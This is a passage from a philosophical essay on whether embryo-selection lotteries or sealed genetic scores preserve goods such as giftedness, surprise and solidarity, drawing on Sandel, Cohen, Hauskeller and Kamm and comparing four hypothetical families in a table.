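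The draw also does not protect her from her parents' expectations after she is born. They know that she scored 55 and may quietly stop expecting much of her. A child can find low expectations as hard to escape as high ones. Deleting the scores would protect her from this and might help her more than the draw does.

### People born under the rule

Chance kept on purpose may become more like natural chance as the people who introduced it die. Someone born fifty years after her country began choosing its council by lot had no part in that decision, and she grew up with the yearly draw as she did with the seasons. She can accept its results without watching herself accept them, so Elster's problem is less serious for her than for Family B.

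This defence is hard to combine with the one about games, because a designer can't defend a lottery to the same person on the grounds that she chose it and that it came to her unchosen. A golfer can't complain about the bunkers, because she agreed to play. Someone born under a lottery didn't agree to it, so it is closer to being unbidden for her, but nobody can say that she accepted the risk. If the country votes every ten years on whether to keep the lottery, there is a better case that she consented, but the lottery is then something that she and her fellow citizens arrange.

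She might appeal to tradition instead. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have some reason to keep a valuable thing just because it already exists. Cohen thought people would have some reason to keep All Souls, his Oxford college, even if they could replace it with something better. The same argument might give people a little reason to keep an old lottery, but it doesn't support founding a new one. Carlsmith thinks people should often just take the better thing, and he complains that Cohen never says how much weight the existing one deserves.

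### Which goods remain

The table shows which goods each family keeps. "If sealed" means that the clinic makes the draw and deletes the scores unread.

| Good | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents can't take credit for the child's talents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly not |
| The child is free of her parents' design | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| The parents can see the child as a gift | Yes | Yes | Above the cut-off | Doubtful |
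| The score comes as a surprise when the child grows up | Yes | If sealed | If sealed | No |
| The parents don't think about a better embryo | Yes | If sealed | If sealed | Yes |
| The parents aren't responsible for declining to choose | No | No | No | Doesn't arise |
| Nobody managed how the child came about | Mostly | No | No | No |

The first three goods require only that nobody selected the result, so a lottery can preserve them. The table lists these goods only as available, since parents may fail to be humble or grateful no matter how they have their child.

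Family B loses surprise and freedom from comparison by looking at the scores, since both depend on not knowing them. If it seals the scores, it comes very close to Family A. The remaining difference is the clinic's involvement, which some couples will mind a great deal and others won't.

Sandel expected the option to choose to bring responsibility, and even Family A bears it. Its parents may have to explain to their daughter why they didn't get tested. But the non-identity problem lightens this burden, because parents who declined to pick the 92 haven't harmed the child they have.

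Solidarity isn't in the table because it depends on how a whole society thinks about luck. Arranged luck may be enough to produce it, since most spectators in the American and Norwegian experiment shared out money that a lottery had assigned. Hauskeller suggests a possible reason. A gift creates an obligation to give in return, but not necessarily to the giver. Parents give to their children what their own parents gave them, and blood donors give to strangers. A lottery prize has no giver, so a grateful winner may well give to the losers.

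Kamm doubts that we need to protect solidarity, because if people can improve themselves and their children, fewer will be badly off and need help. Hauskeller answers that solidarity is part of what makes life worth living, and that without it we would be independent but lonely. Preserving solidarity would be a terrible reason to leave someone ill, but it is a better reason to draw lots for something like a council seat, because people who miss out this year are no worse off than before.

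No lottery can supply the last good in the table. A designer who values it has to leave some things unmeasured, so that there is nothing to draw lots about. Even then, Family A has only part of what a couple had in 1950, because it lives in a society with a clinic and knows what the clinic could have told it. Giving couples the rest would mean having no clinic, and some children would be born with fatal diseases that a test could have found.
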